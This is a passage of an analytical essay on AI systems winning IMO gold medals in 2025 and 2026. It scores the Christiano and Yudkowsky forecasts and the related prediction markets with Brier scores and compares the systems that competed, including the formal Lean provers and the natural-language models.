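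Automatic translation into Lean remained unsolved. Language models did not need it, and people still translated every problem for both Lean systems. Aristotle did translate its own intermediate claims automatically, but a mistake in one of those matters much less than a mistake in the main statement.

The language models also removed the need for a separate geometry system. Luong and Lockhart describe their approach as purely natural language, and the same Gemini model wrote the proofs in every subject. Burnham considered Problem 2, the geometry problem, a grind for people and machines alike. The Lean systems still used specialised geometry engines. ByteDance's engine solved Problem 2 in two seconds once someone had stated it in the engine's language, so using a separate engine added almost no time for these systems.

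The best systems could now solve an easy combinatorics problem, but none solved the hard one. ByteDance Seed AI4Math's *Seed-Prover* (2025) shows the same weakness in combinatorics on older contests. The system proved 72 of 85 past IMO problems in algebra, 42 of 55 in number theory and 7 of 14 in combinatorics. It also proved 30 of the 100 combinatorics problems in CombiBench. AlphaProof had solved about a fifth of its 77 combinatorics problems, but the two collections differ too much for a close comparison.

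### Would AlphaProof's approach have won gold?

DeepMind won gold with a different kind of system from the one that won silver. Luong and Lockhart gave no 2025 score for AlphaProof and said only that work on the formal systems was continuing. The nearest substitute for a test of those systems is Aristotle, which the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes in detail.

Aristotle shares most of AlphaProof's design. Both systems search step by step for a Lean proof, guess answers, use a separate geometry engine and train further during the contest.

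However, Aristotle's network has over 200 billion parameters, while AlphaProof's had 3 billion. Aristotle also uses a language model to draft an informal proof, break it into a chain of short intermediate claims (lemmas) and translate each into Lean before the search tries to prove them. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that were proved, revises the others and starts again.

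Problem 4 shows how the two halves work together. One informal draft confused sequences that decrease at every step with sequences that decrease at some point, an error a human marker might have had to search for. Aristotle repaired the argument when it translated the draft into Lean, and kept the main idea.

Harmonic's result is therefore good evidence that a Lean search with a strong language model on top could solve five of the 2025 problems. It is weaker evidence about AlphaProof, which had no such planner in 2024. The success rates that DeepMind later published allow a rough estimate for an unimproved AlphaProof. Gold required all of the first five problems, and the chance of solving one combinatorics, one geometry, two number theory and one algebra problem of average difficulty is

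0.203 × 0.84 × 0.757 × 0.757 × 0.726 = 7%.

This figure is too low, since the five problems were easier than average. Counting Problem 1 as certain raises the figure to 35%, but Seed-Prover spent a week on that problem, which is a reason not to count it as certain.

A year of development would have added to these chances. Burnham had given DeepMind's formal systems a 70% chance of gold, and most of that probability came from exams with at most one hard combinatorics problem, like the 2025 exam. His forecast looks reasonable if we ignore time, but it is much more doubtful that such a system could have met the students' time limit. The main text of *Aristotle* gives no running time, and Seed-Prover was far too slow in July.

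### Brier scores

An AI won gold by 2025, so a forecast that gave this probability p has a Brier score of (1 − p)². Christiano's 8% forecast scores 0.92² = 0.846. The table also lists the score each forecast would have received if no AI had won.

| Forecast | Probability | Score | Score without a gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
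| Manifold, just after the silver | 69% | 0.096 | 0.476 |
| Manifold, early January 2025 | 85% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| Manifold, about 18 July 2025 | 26% | 0.548 | 0.068 |

A constant forecast of 50% would have scored better than both men and the market in its last week. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave gold a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.955.

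The market's score was best half a year before the contest and got worse as the date approached. Measured in bits, as in the bet, its score on the eventual outcome improved by log₂(69/19) = 1.9 when news of the silver raised the price from 19% to 69%. By the eve of OpenAI's announcement, the price had fallen to 26%, erasing log₂(69/26) = 1.4 bits of that gain.

Part of the decline was reasonable, because the USAMO results in the spring were poor, and a good forecaster may respond to real evidence and be unlucky. The last drop, from 45% to 26%, is harder to defend. It came after the exam, when anyone could read the problems, five of which were moderate by IMO standards. Easy problems raise the gold threshold, because students solve them too, but they also made it more likely that a good system would solve five.

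### One bit for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, which earned him the agreed one bit. Someone who had trusted both men equally on this subject would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, a modest move from 50% to 67%. The result does not make 16% a good forecast, since Yudkowsky had also thought that a gold probably would not happen.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a full success, but by less. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should therefore rise from 25% to something below the 40% he had named for a full success.

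This condition applied in 2025. Problem 6 was on combinatorics and Problem 3 was on number theory, so Problem 6 was the hardest under his rule. No AI solved it. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem has a Brier score of 0.0016. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that question, so Christiano gained no bits from it. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the result of the bet was less clear-cut than it looked.

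The two forecasts also scored so differently because Christiano expected machines to fail on hard, ad hoc problems. They did fail on one, but they could reach the gold threshold without solving it.

### The same event, resolved yes and no

The Manifold market on the bet rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter thought the announcement alone did not yet meet the bet's standards. The market resolved "yes" after Christiano confirmed the success. Google's gold also fits the terms of the market restricted to the 2025 contest.

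Another Manifold question was whether an AI publicly available before the contest would win gold. It resolved "no" on 29 July. OpenAI did not plan to release its model for several months, and Google was only beginning to offer a version of its own to selected testers. Huang and Yang obtained their result with the released Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the solutions were public.

The July golds did not satisfy the Metaculus question about an open-source AI either, because both models were closed. The Metaculus median for a publicly available language model had been November 2025. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI expected the company's model to come out around the end of the year, so the November forecast was probably better than it looked in July, when private systems won gold first.

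Traders put about $1 million through Polymarket's contract *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. Its title seems to describe exactly what happened, but "yes" cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades, because the contract relied on two prize bodies and a closed model could satisfy neither. A trader who correctly predicted the gold and held "yes" to the end would have lost almost all of their stake.

Polymarket used the same two sources when it asked the question again for 2026. Some traders on *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* nevertheless paid 82 cents for "yes", apparently hoping that one of the sources would confirm a gold this time. That price combines a forecast of whether an AI will win gold with a forecast of whether a source will confirm it, so we can't infer the first without estimating the second.

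### Right about the gold, wrong about the route

Brier scores for "any AI" give full credit to people who expected a different AI to win. Manifold's market was right to favor gold, but in January 2025 more than half of its 83% probability came from the expectation that formal methods would succeed. Language models writing in words won the gold instead.

The people who had expected AlphaProof to improve like AlphaZero were in the same position. They could point to Aristotle as a sign that their approach could also work, but Aristotle relied on a language model for its plans. The trader who had concluded from o1 that a model needed only more time for hard problems, not special mathematical training, came closer to what OpenAI described. Another trader had expected the winner to be more than a language model and was wrong about both golds.

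Burnham's forecasts are easier to judge because they treated the routes separately. He had given a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Two language models solved Problem 3, which gives this forecast a score of 0.903. He had a fair excuse, because he had chosen those problems as examples of hard ones and the 2025 Problem 3 was unusually easy. He admitted that language models had become better at proofs sooner than he expected, but was otherwise pleased with his predictions.

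Hardly anyone had published a forecast that a language model would win gold within the time limit, though it would have been the most valuable one to get right. The closest was Burnham's forecast of a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems. It was correct, with a score of 0.16, but three problems was two fewer than gold required.

### How much the result meant

Mowshowitz found the gold unexpected, but he cared less about the medal than about how the companies had won it. OpenAI said it had used general training methods and had done very little work specific to the IMO. If so, the same methods might improve reasoning in subjects where a computer cannot easily check the answer. Mowshowitz noted that the evidence for OpenAI's account was mostly the company's own word, but he believed the main claim. The odd, clipped English of the proofs made him more inclined to believe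 that OpenAI had done something new.

Google's system was more specialised. It had trained on additional theorem-proving data and was given a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips on how to approach the IMO. This makes the score weaker evidence of general ability, but it doesn't invalidate the medal, since students receive coaching too. The critic Gary Marcus said at the time that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of the generality that OpenAI's supporters assumed.

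Burnham argued in August that we learned little from the contest because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far too hard to be informative. Deep Think had solved a 30M problem from the USAMO in May. The results also didn't show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, whose hardest solved problem in 2024 was rated 40M, and a hard but less extreme Problem 6 would have been a better test.

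Burnham is persuasive about the limits of what AI could do, but a gold medal also depends on reliability. A model that solves each of five problems 80% of the time will solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per problem, the chance is 77%. That improvement more than doubles the chance of gold without requiring the model to solve a harder problem. Burnham himself counted reliability as the real accomplishment, since each model had only one submission and neither left a logical gap in its five proofs.

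According to Wei, OpenAI's model also recognized that it had no correct solution to Problem 6. In the USAMO test that spring, models had nearly always presented failed answers as correct. Forecasters who had treated this as a serious obstacle were right about the models available at the time, but at least one laboratory seems to have largely overcome it within four months.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results without knowing the conditions. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days for each problem, or puts them in a machine that speeds up time. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow textbooks and computer algebra, let all six students work together, or hint at promising approaches. The leader could also submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw if the team did badly. Tao argued that a student who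 might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these conditions. He declined to comment on any result whose makers had not disclosed their methods in advance.

Some of his examples closely match the AI entries. Parallel thinking resembles a team working together, and a large computer cluster resembles the time machine. In 2024, translators rewrote the questions for AlphaProof. These differences make a machine's 35 points hard to compare with a student's or another machine's.

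Unlimited hardware and automatic selection among many candidate proofs matter much less for the forecasts. Christiano's terms allowed both, so a gold won under those conditions was what he and Yudkowsky had forecast. Quiet withdrawals matter even less. If five more laboratories had tried and failed, an AI would still have won gold, although the result would be weaker evidence about AI systems in general.

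Kevin Buzzard's doubts were about what would come after the Olympiad. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help any of the research mathematicians there. In July 2025 he called it a big open question whether machines could go from school techniques to modern research. Mowshowitz replied to this kind of argument that AI had just moved from ten-minute problems to hundred-minute problems, and he saw no reason for the progress to stop there.

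### Surprise inside OpenAI

Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team under Wei had pursued an idea few people believed in and achieved something even fewer thought possible. In 2021, Wei's doctoral adviser had asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a collection of contest problems much easier than the Olympiad's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

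If many people at OpenAI did not expect the gold, traders outside the company could hardly have predicted it in detail. This only partly excuses the low price in July, because the question was whether any company would succeed. Google reached the same score with a somewhat different method, and Harmonic and ByteDance eventually solved the same five problems with Lean. Even without knowing about OpenAI's new technique, an outsider could have judged that several well-funded attempts were likely and that one of them might work.

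### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished the exam, and they then had a set time to submit their solutions. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers received the solutions for grading.

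General models did as well. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all four scored 42. OpenAI and Anthropic make general-purpose language models, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the ability would not stay confined to special contest systems.

A perfect score requires solving every combinatorics problem, and every IMO paper from 2015 to 2025 had at least one. Full marks do not seem to have been easy to get in 2026. Seven of the 666 students got them (1.1%), compared with five of about 630 in 2025 (0.8%). These shares do not show how hard the combinatorics was, so they cannot prove that the same systems would have solved the 2025 tiling problem.

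Combinatorics was not a lasting barrier to a full score. The best AI systems missed two combinatorics problems in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and the first perfect scores came one contest later.
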